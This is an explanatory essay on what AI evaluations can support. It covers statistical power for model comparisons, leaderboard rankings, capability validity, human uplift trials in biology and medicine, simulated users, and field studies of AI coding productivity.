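To claim that one model beats another, an evaluator must show that the gap is larger than chance would produce. The usual mistake is to compare the two models' separate error bars. If both models answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference follows from

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2·Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose A scores 80% and B 77% on 500 questions. Treated as separate samples, the 3-point gap has a standard error of 2.6 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose they disagree on only 25 questions, with A right on 20 and B right on 5. The standard error falls to 1.0 point, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends paired comparisons (2025) in general, because they add statistical power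 at no extra cost. If questions share a passage or a language, the standard error also needs a term for their correlation, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains.

Evaluators can calculate in advance the smallest gap between two systems that their benchmark can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), which presents a benchmark for routing requests in twelve languages, estimates this gap as about 3.42·√(d/n) with 80% power and a 1% significance level, where n is the number of items and d is the share on which the two systems disagree. Pairs of its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the 322 items, so the smallest gap it can detect among them is about 3.6 points, which is more than the largest observed gap of 2.8 points.

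Differences in rare harms are much harder to detect. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a harm rate of 0.5% and one of 1%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Those 520 prompts are enough to show that a single model's rate is probably below 1%, so a benchmark that is large enough to certify one model can still be too small to compare two.

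A gap that fails the test does not show that the models are equally good. To claim that, the evaluator must choose a margin and show that the difference lies within it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates that a claim of equivalence within 2 points needs 2,164 items from MMLU or 749 from GPQA, a harder benchmark, even if the true difference is zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

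### A ranking and "state of the art"

A ranking of ten models implies 45 pairwise claims. Dong and colleagues tested all 45 for the top ten agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of 1 September 2026 and found no significant differences. The ten scores spanned 3.6 points, but a gap had to be about 6.3 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When the researchers corrected the top 30 agents' results with stricter tests, 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed swapped places. Randomly deleting the same share of passes as the correction removed swapped about as many, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise. But the correction did shrink the group of agents indistinguishable from the leader, from 23 to five. Publishing such groups, or tiers, instead of ranks would keep a leaderboard's claims within its evidence ceiling.

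Some rankings fail to separate models because pass/fail scoring discards information. ALE-Bench has 40 programming-contest problems, and its graded scores separate the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues recorded only whether each answer matched the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier. Graded scores helped less on benchmarks where pass/fail marks already separated the leaders.

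The claim that a model is "state of the art" suggests more than first place. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a peer-reviewed argument about how researchers use the phrase, proposes three checks on a model that leads by average score:

- **Size.** The average lead, divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, exceeds 0.2.
- **Consistency.** The model wins on more than 60% of tasks.
- **Stability.** Reversing the order requires removing more than 20% of tasks.

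Suppose model A beats B by 10 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. A ranks first with an average lead of 0.1 points, but it fails three checks: it wins on 10% of tasks, its lead is 0.03 standard deviations of the per-task score differences, and removing the one task it won puts B ahead.

Oh applied the checks to pairs of leading models on ten leaderboards, and just over half of the pairs failed at least one. The failure rate was 39% on MMLU and 44% on LiveBench, both language-model benchmarks. It was 75% on a time-series benchmark that squares each error, which lets one unusual dataset dominate the average. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where authors are most likely to claim state of the art. A pair can also differ significantly and still fail a check. On MMLU, 75% of pairs differed significantly and 39% failed at least one check,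 so at least 14% did both.

Oh found similar failure rates with 7 and with 57 MMLU subjects and concludes that adding tasks would not solve the problem. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three checks describe how a lead is spread across tasks, and adding tasks gives no reason for that to change. More tasks would still make the average more precise. Another objection is that buyers care only about the average. Oh accepts that averages help identify good models but not that they justify claims of broad superiority. That distinction seems right, and "ranks first on this benchmark, winning on 55% of tasks" would satisfy both sides.

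### A capability

The claim that a model has medical knowledge covers more than the questions on any benchmark. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul argues that a ranking needs only reliability, meaning that repeating the test gives the same order, while a capability claim needs validity beyond the benchmark's own questions. Rankings within groups of models barely changed across 264,761 paraphrased questions. Scores fell from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but the ranking held. The newer tasks may simply be harder, so the drop alone does not show that the first score overstated ability. Two models with perfect scores differed about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrase, which is stronger evidence that a score alone cannot support a capability claim.

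*When benchmark inferences do not compose* traces the difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. Each one equally fits the hypothesis that emeralds are "grue", meaning green if already examined and blue if examined later. The two hypotheses predict different colours for the next emerald, but the observations so far cannot decide between them. Likewise, a score of 90% on the medical exam fits both "the model has medical knowledge" and "the model recognises diseases from textbook descriptions". These hypotheses make the same predictions for every exam question but different ones for a patient who writes "my chest feels funny". The paper calls an extension from observed to unobserved cases "projectible" if there is good reason to make it. It recommends gathering evidence where the rival hypotheses disagree,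 for example by rewriting the questions in patients' words or holding back whole families of questions.

Average scores can hide the result of such a test. The same paper describes a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, scores on individual items typically changed by 6.8 points, but the average score typically changed by only 0.7 points because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. A claim that a model is robust to distraction therefore needs results for individual items.

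Validity may also fail to carry over from one model to the next. In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon argues that evaluators have to validate a benchmark and a system together, because the same score can support different conclusions about systems that were optimised differently. If two models score 90% on a medical benchmark but only one was trained on thousands of exam-style questions, the score is better evidence of medical knowledge in the other. On this view, saturation is a reason to write a harder benchmark, but it may also show that scores have stopped tracking the capability. Schmon proposes a short "Validity Transfer Report" in which benchmark authors state the assumptions that let a validation carry over to new systems.

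The argument is mainly conceptual, but *When benchmark inferences do not compose* cites an analysis that gives it some support. On four benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. If the relations between scores change this much with a new type of model, a validation done on earlier models may not apply to it. The analysis is preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to establish what replaced the common factor.

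### Behaviour on real inputs

A clean result on test prompts puts no upper bound on the harm rate in real use unless the evaluator assumes something about how the test prompts relate to real ones. Suppose a model gives patients safe advice in English and dangerous advice in Welsh. A test in English will always come out clean, whether 1% or 90% of patients write in Welsh. Adding prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't extend it to other kinds of input, so even a million English prompts would leave the harm rate among patients unknown.

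A linking assumption can supply the missing limit, and it is easier to challenge when stated as a number. If no type of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most ten times the rate on test inputs. The bound of 0.57% from 520 clean prompts then becomes 5.7%. No such multiple works in the Welsh example, because Welsh appears in real messages but not in the test.

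There is some evidence that test inputs differ from real ones. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. But they were designed to resemble attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

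Evaluators often combine several studies to support a claim about real use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that chaining two well-supported inferences does not guarantee a well-supported conclusion. In its example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own texts. These findings do not establish that the reviewed drafts are reliable, because neither study measured how often the search misses a decisive case. If it misses one in 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both findings remain true. Multiplying 90% by 99% does not account for these omissions.

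A chain can fail even when both studies measure the same thing. Suppose a high-scoring system makes errors in 10% of its drafts and a low-scoring one in 40%, and reviewers who check an equal number of drafts from each catch 90% of the errors overall. An evaluator who combined these figures would predict that errors remain in 1% of the high-scoring system's drafts and 4% of the low-scoring system's. But the high-scoring system's errors may be subtler. If reviewers catch only half of them but all of the low-scoring system's, the overall rate is still 90%, yet errors remain in 5% of the high-scoring system's drafts and none of the low-scoring system's. To rule this out, the evaluator has to check whether the reviewers' success depends on which system wrote the draft.

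Replacing the chain is often easier than repairing it. The clinic could draw a random sample of its own patients' messages, have the model answer them and ask clinicians to grade the answers. The grades would support a claim about how well the model answers such messages, without settling whether it has medical knowledge in general. They would still be benchmark evidence, because no patient would see the answers.

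## What studies with people under controlled conditions can support

Clinicians who grade a model's answers to patients' messages learn how good the answers are, but not what patients would do with them. Researchers have to watch people use the model to find that out, and they need a comparable group without the model to learn whether it helps. An uplift study compares these two groups under conditions the researchers control.

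### How an uplift study works

A typical study has five steps:

1. Recruit people who resemble the population in the claim.
2. Draw lots to decide who gets access to the model.
3. Give both groups the same tasks, the same time and the same other tools.
4. Score the work without knowing which group produced it.
5. Compare the groups as the lottery formed them, counting people who dropped out or never opened the model.

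If struggling participants drop out of the group with the model but stay in the other, comparing only those who finished will make the model look better than it is. Counting everyone in the group they were assigned to keeps the balance that random assignment created, and the comparison then estimates the effect of offering the model.

A trial of laboratory skills shows what the steps involve in practice. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, all of whom took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, on laptops that blocked AI tools. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants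 worked on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and participants received goals but no instructions. Staff tested the samples in mixed batches without knowing whose they were. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, the share of participants who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

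Random assignment means that any difference between the two groups comes from access to the models or from chance. The result applies only to these participants, these tasks and the models available that summer. Extending it to trained biologists, people with a strong motive to succeed, or models released later requires a linking assumption, just as a benchmark claim does.

### A null result that leaves an effect open

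In the group with language models, 4 of 77 participants completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone randomised | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
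| A "typical" task, estimated after the trial | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The interval in the first row is compatible with a model that cuts novices' success rate by three quarters and with one that multiplies it by 2.6. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put that group ahead. Concluding that "AI gives novices no uplift in virology" would therefore overstate the evidence as badly as concluding that a model helps patients because it passed an exam.

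The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. A claim of "no meaningful uplift" needs a margin chosen in advance, as does a claim that two models are equally good. If the models made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need roughly 460 people per group, six times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the odds.

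Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the low success rates limit what the main result can show. But they conclude in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", and the interval supports this only if "substantially" means more than 2.6-fold. The evidence does support saying that the trial detected no effect on completing the core tasks and could easily have missed a doubling.

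The more encouraging results need the same caution. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. But they turned to this analysis after the trial, the interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, and five tasks are too few to say much about a typical task. The estimate also applies to a single task, not the whole sequence. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, but these are not 22 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also passed the first five.

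The best single result is for cell culture, where the language-model group also succeeded about six days earlier (p = 0.02). However, the difference in success rates is statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and excluding the others after random assignment weakens that comparison. Success on later tasks is harder to interpret because participants had to pass cell culture before they could start producing virus, so an effect of the models on virus production would include any effect on who got that far.

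Benchmarks from the same period gave a very different impression. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on tests of laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting and cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and they cite work in which leading models outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. Yet participants had the most trouble getting useful help with cloning, where the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often.

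The contrast does not show that the benchmark scores were wrong. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, while the novices had to work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and then carry out the procedure by hand. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The trial suggests these explanations but did not test them. Its result is also compatible with a 2.6-fold improvement, so it cannot be used to measure the gap between benchmark and laboratory performance.

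### A chatbot that knows more than its users learn

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to separate the model's knowledge from its effect on people. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. For each scenario, they chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

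When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. People without the models chose the right level of care about as often as those who used them, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

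In the transcripts, information appears to have been lost in both directions between participants and models. Each model suggested a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of its conversations, well below its rate when given the full text. Participants then left many of these correct suggestions out of their answers. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. Choosing among the suggestions was also hard, since the models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only about a third were correct. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

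Part of the gap in identifying conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so answers that named more conditions had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.3 on average. This does not affect the comparison between the groups of participants, which is the comparison that random assignment supports.

This trial's null result is much more informative than the laboratory study's. With 600 answers per group and accuracy near 43%, the confidence interval for the difference in choosing the right care extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, or slightly more because most participants answered twice. The trial would almost certainly have detected a 15-point improvement in accuracy. It therefore supports the claim that these three chatbots gave UK adults no large advantage over their usual sources in judging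 written cases.

The study cannot support claims about patients. The participants were not ill, and the researchers replaced 98 people whose chatbot had failed to respond, so the results apply to a service without outages. The trial also ran in autumn 2024, with models that are now old. Bean and colleagues conclude that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care. This recommendation is reasonable but depends on how much benefit a health service should demand, which no trial can settle.

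Results may differ for users who know more. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 736 paired decisions by 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. As its title indicates, accuracy rose, but the physicians also relied on the model when they should not have. The two studies differ in their tasks, models and designs, so they do not show that medical training explains the different results. Still, neither the general claim that chatbots help people make medical decisions nor the claim that they do not is consistent with both studies.

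### What lowers a trial's ceiling

A causal claim needs more than randomisation. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about the problems they had met in running such studies. The sample is small and mostly American, with only one person from an AI company. Hong and one co-author also worked on the laboratory trial. But the practitioners had first-hand experience of work that often goes unpublished, and several of the problems they described directly limit what a study can claim.

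The model may change during the study. One practitioner noticed that a model had started to refuse far more requests under the same name, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone in the model group at once, the comparison between groups can remain valid, but the estimand becomes the effect of a changing service instead of one model. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last weeks of their trial, so their result concerns access to the leading models of three companies over that summer and cannot support a claim about GPT-5.

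People in the control group may use AI anyway, since they can often open a chatbot on a phone. Suppose using the model raises success by 10 percentage points, and everyone in the model group uses it, but so does a fifth of the control group. The measured difference shrinks to 8 points, and the researchers need about 56% more participants to detect it. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues list several remedies, including restricted laptops and a chance after the study to admit cheating without penalty.

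Users also differ in skill, and they improve. A practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. A trial with beginners can therefore support a claim about beginners now, while the people who decide whether to release a model often want to know what users will be able to do in a few years. Comparing heavier and lighter users within a trial does not solve this. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and took this as evidence against a simple relation between use and success. But the amount of use was not randomly assigned, and participants who were struggling may have asked the models for more help, which would hide a benefit.

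Many uplift studies are also small. The ones the practitioners discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and half the control group succeeding, the model would have to raise the success rate by about 25 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A smaller effect could still matter a great deal, especially if the task is dangerous. Researchers who study misuse also usually have to pick one route to the harm, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others.

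*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* addresses concerns like these with 33 guidelines. Under these, researchers should fix the model version, monitor AI use in both groups, and plan for differences between skilled and unskilled users. If participants share tips, as pupils in a class do, researchers should randomise whole classes. The guidelines also set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. By that standard, the cell-culture result among regular attenders is only suggestive. A study needs about 70% more participants to meet the stricter threshold with the same 80% power, which many teams cannot afford.

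The most useful part of the guidelines for someone checking a write-up is a template in which the author names the population, the kind of access, the comparison, the outcome, the estimated effect and the period. Filled in for the laboratory trial, it might read: "Among novices attempting three set laboratory tasks, assignment to mid-2025 language models plus the internet, compared with the internet alone, changed the share who completed all three within eight weeks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Claims about other people, tasks or models need further evidence." Under the guidelines, a claim that does not fit the template is probably overstated. Their authors acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, but the template is useful even if some of the 33 guidelines turn out not to be.

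### Why simulated users do not count

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers replace the participants with language models. They give a model a short persona to play, such as "a 30-year-old man", and compare how this simulated user responds to two versions of a product. This seems even better than randomly assigning people to versions, because the same persona can try both.

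Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the two simulated users may not be the same person. A short persona leaves almost everything unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from the whole conversation, including the product's replies. In their example, a simulated man talks to one of two fitness coaches. A real man would be equally fit whichever coach he met, but the model may begin to play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally.

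In symbols, let L be the attributes in the persona, x a full description of a person, and a the version of the product. A real trial estimates

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x] · P(x | L),

where the mix of people, P(x | L), is the same for both versions. The simulation instead produces

E[Y | a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x] · P(x | a, L),

where the mix can depend on the version. Suppose two medical chatbots are equally useless, and simulated users choose as the clinic's patients did, with easy readers right 80% of the time and the rest 40%. One chatbot writes in technical language, and three quarters of its simulated users turn out to be easy readers. The other writes plainly, and only a quarter of its simulated users are. The simulation then shows the same spurious gap of 20 points that self-selection produced in the clinic's records, which is why Lin and colleagues call such an experiment an observational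 study. Changing the chatbot did change what the simulator wrote, but that is not an effect on a fixed group of people.

To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about traits that the product could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between versions, the simulated population has drifted. They measure the drift as

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | a = 1, L) − P(z | a = 0, L)|,

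which is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. In the chatbot example, asking about reading skill would give 0.5. Small samples produce some apparent drift by chance, and a badly chosen question can miss real drift. Lin and colleagues found evidence of drift in several major families of models. Adding relevant traits to the persona reduced it, but adding less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

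Even if simulated users didn't drift, they might not behave like people. Bean and colleagues checked this by repeating their medical study with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. They were also too uniform, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing care, people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated. One practitioner in the interviews suggested a more modest use for simulated participants, trying out a study's instructions and tasks before recruiting people.

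### Two benchmarks with "human" in the name

Whether a study used people or simulated users matters when a benchmark describes its results in terms of humans. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks where a human participant can supply missing details, correct drafts or approve actions. The tasks cover six areas, from airline bookings to research, and the participant's level of authority varies. Compared with an agent working alone, equal partnership raised the task score by up to 36.7 points and completed up to 65.4% of the tasks that the agent had failed. Wu and colleagues conclude that human participation can substantially improve results, but that more participation does not always help.

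The ceiling for that conclusion depends on who fills the human role. HAS-Bench defines the human's part through personas and rules about when to intervene, so that researchers can repeat the same task under different settings. If a language model follows those rules, the results are benchmark evidence about agents paired with a simulated partner. A claim about human participation requires people in that role, with their delays, mistakes and misunderstandings. The size of the gain also depends on how much information the task withholds from the agent. In one airline example, the agent working alone keeps the customer in business class, while the agent that can ask learns that the customer wants economy. Wu and colleagues make many comparisons of this kind. Such tasks fairly test whether an agent asks the right question, but they do not show how much an average customer would contribute.

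*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. The paper is explicit that its users are simulated, but such users can't show the impact on humans that its title refers to. Another language model judged whether the tested model showed behaviours that experts consider good or bad for wellbeing, such as guiding a student's reasoning or doing the homework for them. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. Because the scenarios put pressure on the model to misbehave, the second figure can't be used to estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

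Human experts reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts, and the majority agreed with 83.3% of them. This supports the claim that the judge usually recognises the behaviour. It doesn't show whether the behaviour changed anyone's wellbeing, because no one's wellbeing was at stake in the conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accordingly often describe the scores as a measure of how consistently models show the defined behaviours in simulated conversations. They also write that evaluations must ultimately relate such behaviours to validated human outcomes. A direct test would randomly assign students to a model that scores well or one that scores badly on guiding their reasoning, and later give both groups an exam without AI.

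## What evidence from real use can support

Trials with volunteers show what people do under conditions that researchers set. A clinic that wants to know what its own patients do has to measure real use, but measuring real use does not by itself identify an effect.

Descriptions of field research often merge descriptive and causal questions. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a white paper for their own testing programme, Schwartz and Waters (2026) write that long-running field studies and monitoring across sites can show how people use AI and "with what consequences". They say such evidence can help answer questions such as whether a tool creates rework for staff or saves them time. Monitoring can show how long staff spend on each task, but whether the tool saves time is a causal question that needs a comparison.

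### Usage logs and surveys

A usage log supports claims about who used a system, when and how often, if it captures that use. The simplest check is comparison with a second record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that kept logs from its two main AI coding tools and also labelled AI-written code. According to the logs, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis, or 20%, never used AI. But 36 of those 113 had submitted code with the AI label, which lowers the figure to 14%.

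Even with a complete log, a comparison of users with non-users is confounded. At this company, developers who took up AI early were submitting far more code than their colleagues before they adopted it.

Surveys can cover uses of AI that logs don't record, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Questions about AI's effects are even harder to answer because respondents have to imagine their work without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence but a flawed one, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. If a survey asks how much time AI saved, the answers support a claim about how much time people believe it saved. Measuring the time for some of the same tasks would show how inaccurate those beliefs are.

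### Before-and-after comparisons

Suppose 60% of the clinic's patients booked the right care in February, the clinic introduced the model in March, and 70% booked the right care in April. Attributing the 10-point rise to the model assumes that the figure would otherwise have stayed at 60%. That assumption looks doubtful if bookings were already improving before March, or if they also improved among patients who had no access to the model.

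He and colleagues report a much larger rise. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity, measured by merged pull requests, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. New staff do not explain the rise, because the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3-fold.

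It is therefore well supported that pull requests per developer doubled, but not that AI caused the increase. Developers also had a public target to meet, and the company was changing how it reviewed code. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of AI.

The timing of adoption can also make a tool look more effective than it is. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) points out that developers tend to try a new coding tool during a busy spell. Commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 259% in the first week after developers in the study adopted a coding agent, but the increase later settled at about 110%. To avoid crediting the tool with extra work that came from the busy spell, the study compared each adopter with a similar developer who had also submitted a pull request on the matching date.

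### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can show how much would have changed without the model. Suppose the clinic has two branches and introduces the model only at the north branch.

| Right bookings | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North branch (gets the model) | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| South branch (no model) | 58% | 63% | +5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | **+5 points** |

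The difference-in-differences estimate is (70 − 60) − (63 − 58) = 5 points. The branches do not need to start at the same level. They need parallel trends, meaning that without the model, bookings at the north branch would have risen by the same 5 points as at the south branch. In general,

estimate = effect of the model + (change the north branch would have had anyway − change at the south branch),

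and parallel trends make the term in brackets zero.

Now suppose the north branch also hired a second nurse for its phone line in the week the model arrived, and the nurse alone raised right bookings by 4 points. The model then contributed only 1 point, but the table and the estimate stay the same. If the nurse instead raised right bookings by 7 points, the model lowered them by 2, and the estimate is still +5. Data from more patients would not separate the two effects. The usual check, whether the branches moved in parallel before March, would not separate them either, because the nurse had not started yet.

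Such a change can show up among people the model could not have affected. If patients who book only by phone cannot use the model, their bookings should change equally at both branches. If their bookings rose 4 points more at the north branch, that would suggest a cause other than the model. If both branches had hired an equally useful nurse, the effect would have cancelled out in the comparison between them.

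Organisations often introduce a tool in stages, which gives researchers many adoption dates to compare. But the estimated effect can be wrong if later adopters are compared with earlier ones for whom the tool's effect is still growing. Suppose the model adds 2 points in its first month at a branch and a total of 8 by its second, as patients learn to use it. The east branch starts in March and the west branch in April. Between March and April, the west branch gains 2 points and the east branch gains 6, so an analyst who uses the east branch as the comparison group for the west will estimate an effect of −4 points, although the model helped at both. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each adopter only with those who have not adopted yet.

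He et al. use this staged design. They align developers by the month each first used AI and compare each developer's output with their own earlier output, adjusting for changes among their coworkers. The company-wide target affected everyone at once, so its effect cancels out if developers with and without AI responded to it equally. The study's estimates vary widely depending on the comparison used.

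| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, with no adjustment | 2.09 times |
| Gain predicted at April 2026 levels of AI use, adjusted for company-wide changes each month | 1.46 times |
| Average step after adoption, with one adjustment for the period after the target | 1.42 times |
| The same step, adjusted for company-wide changes each month | 1.22 times |
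| Callaway–Sant'Anna method, using only developers who had not yet adopted for comparison | 1.18 times (not significant) |
| Borusyak method, with the same restriction | 1.14 times (p < 0.10) |

He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. It includes a gain that grows with accumulated AI use, which they call an association because productive developers also accumulate more use. The evidence supports a rise of between 14% and 42% from adoption itself, and the two methods designed for staged adoption give estimates at the lower end of that range.

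They attribute the lower figures to a steep company-wide rise in output in early 2026, which these methods treat as an effect of the calendar and not of AI. This may be right, but it is probably incomplete. When effects grow over time, using earlier adopters for comparison usually makes an estimate too low, as in the example of the east and west branches, so excluding those adopters should have raised the estimate. Another possible reason is that the main analysis counts a developer as using AI only in months with recorded use. A developer who submits little code in a quiet month may also have no reason to open the tool, which would make AI look more effective than it is.

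Some of the study's checks support a causal reading, since output was flat before developers adopted AI and rose only afterwards. But the researchers concluded that they could not separate the effects of three new AI models from the general rise. They had looked for a jump in output after each model's release. As a check, they repeated the analysis with an invented release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

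They also describe their estimates as an "upper bound" rather than an industry average, because the company had generous AI budgets, many new projects and strong encouragement to use the tools. The bound is a judgement about how favourable the setting was, so a better-placed company could still gain more.

### The choice of outcome changes the headline

All of these estimates count pull requests, which the company had made its official target. Developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days accounted for only about a fifth of the gain at April 2026 levels of use. But He and colleagues state that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

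Other outcomes at the same company were less favorable. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and spending per pull request on one of the AI tools rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss code that is merely hard to maintain. The evidence supports the claim that pull requests per developer doubled, but calling this a doubling of productivity assumes that an average pull request is worth as much as before and ignores the cost.

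Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure several outcomes, from writing code to publishing software. They estimated the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Outcome | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
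| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions of software) | 1.3 times |

The same study could thus produce the headline "AI raises coding activity by 180%" or "AI raises software releases by 30%". Releases are closer to what software users care about, but released software isn't necessarily useful. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps mostly grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. This usage trend has no comparison group, so it does not show that AI failed to increase use.

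The fall from 180% to 30% is also hard to interpret because the two figures describe partly different people. To calculate a percentage change in releases, the researchers had to drop everyone who had published none in the weeks before adoption. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the analysis of commits included 17,346 developers, of whom 2,800 remained in the analysis of releases.

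The average gain of 180% is the mean of each developer's own percentage change, so it doesn't show that total commits rose by 180%. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 13%. Less active developers gained more in this study, so the difference matters for predicting total output.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review code and decide what to publish. In their model, σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort, and θ measures how strongly output at the next stage responds to the supply of code. If human effort stays fixed and σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply output at the next stage by at most

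(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

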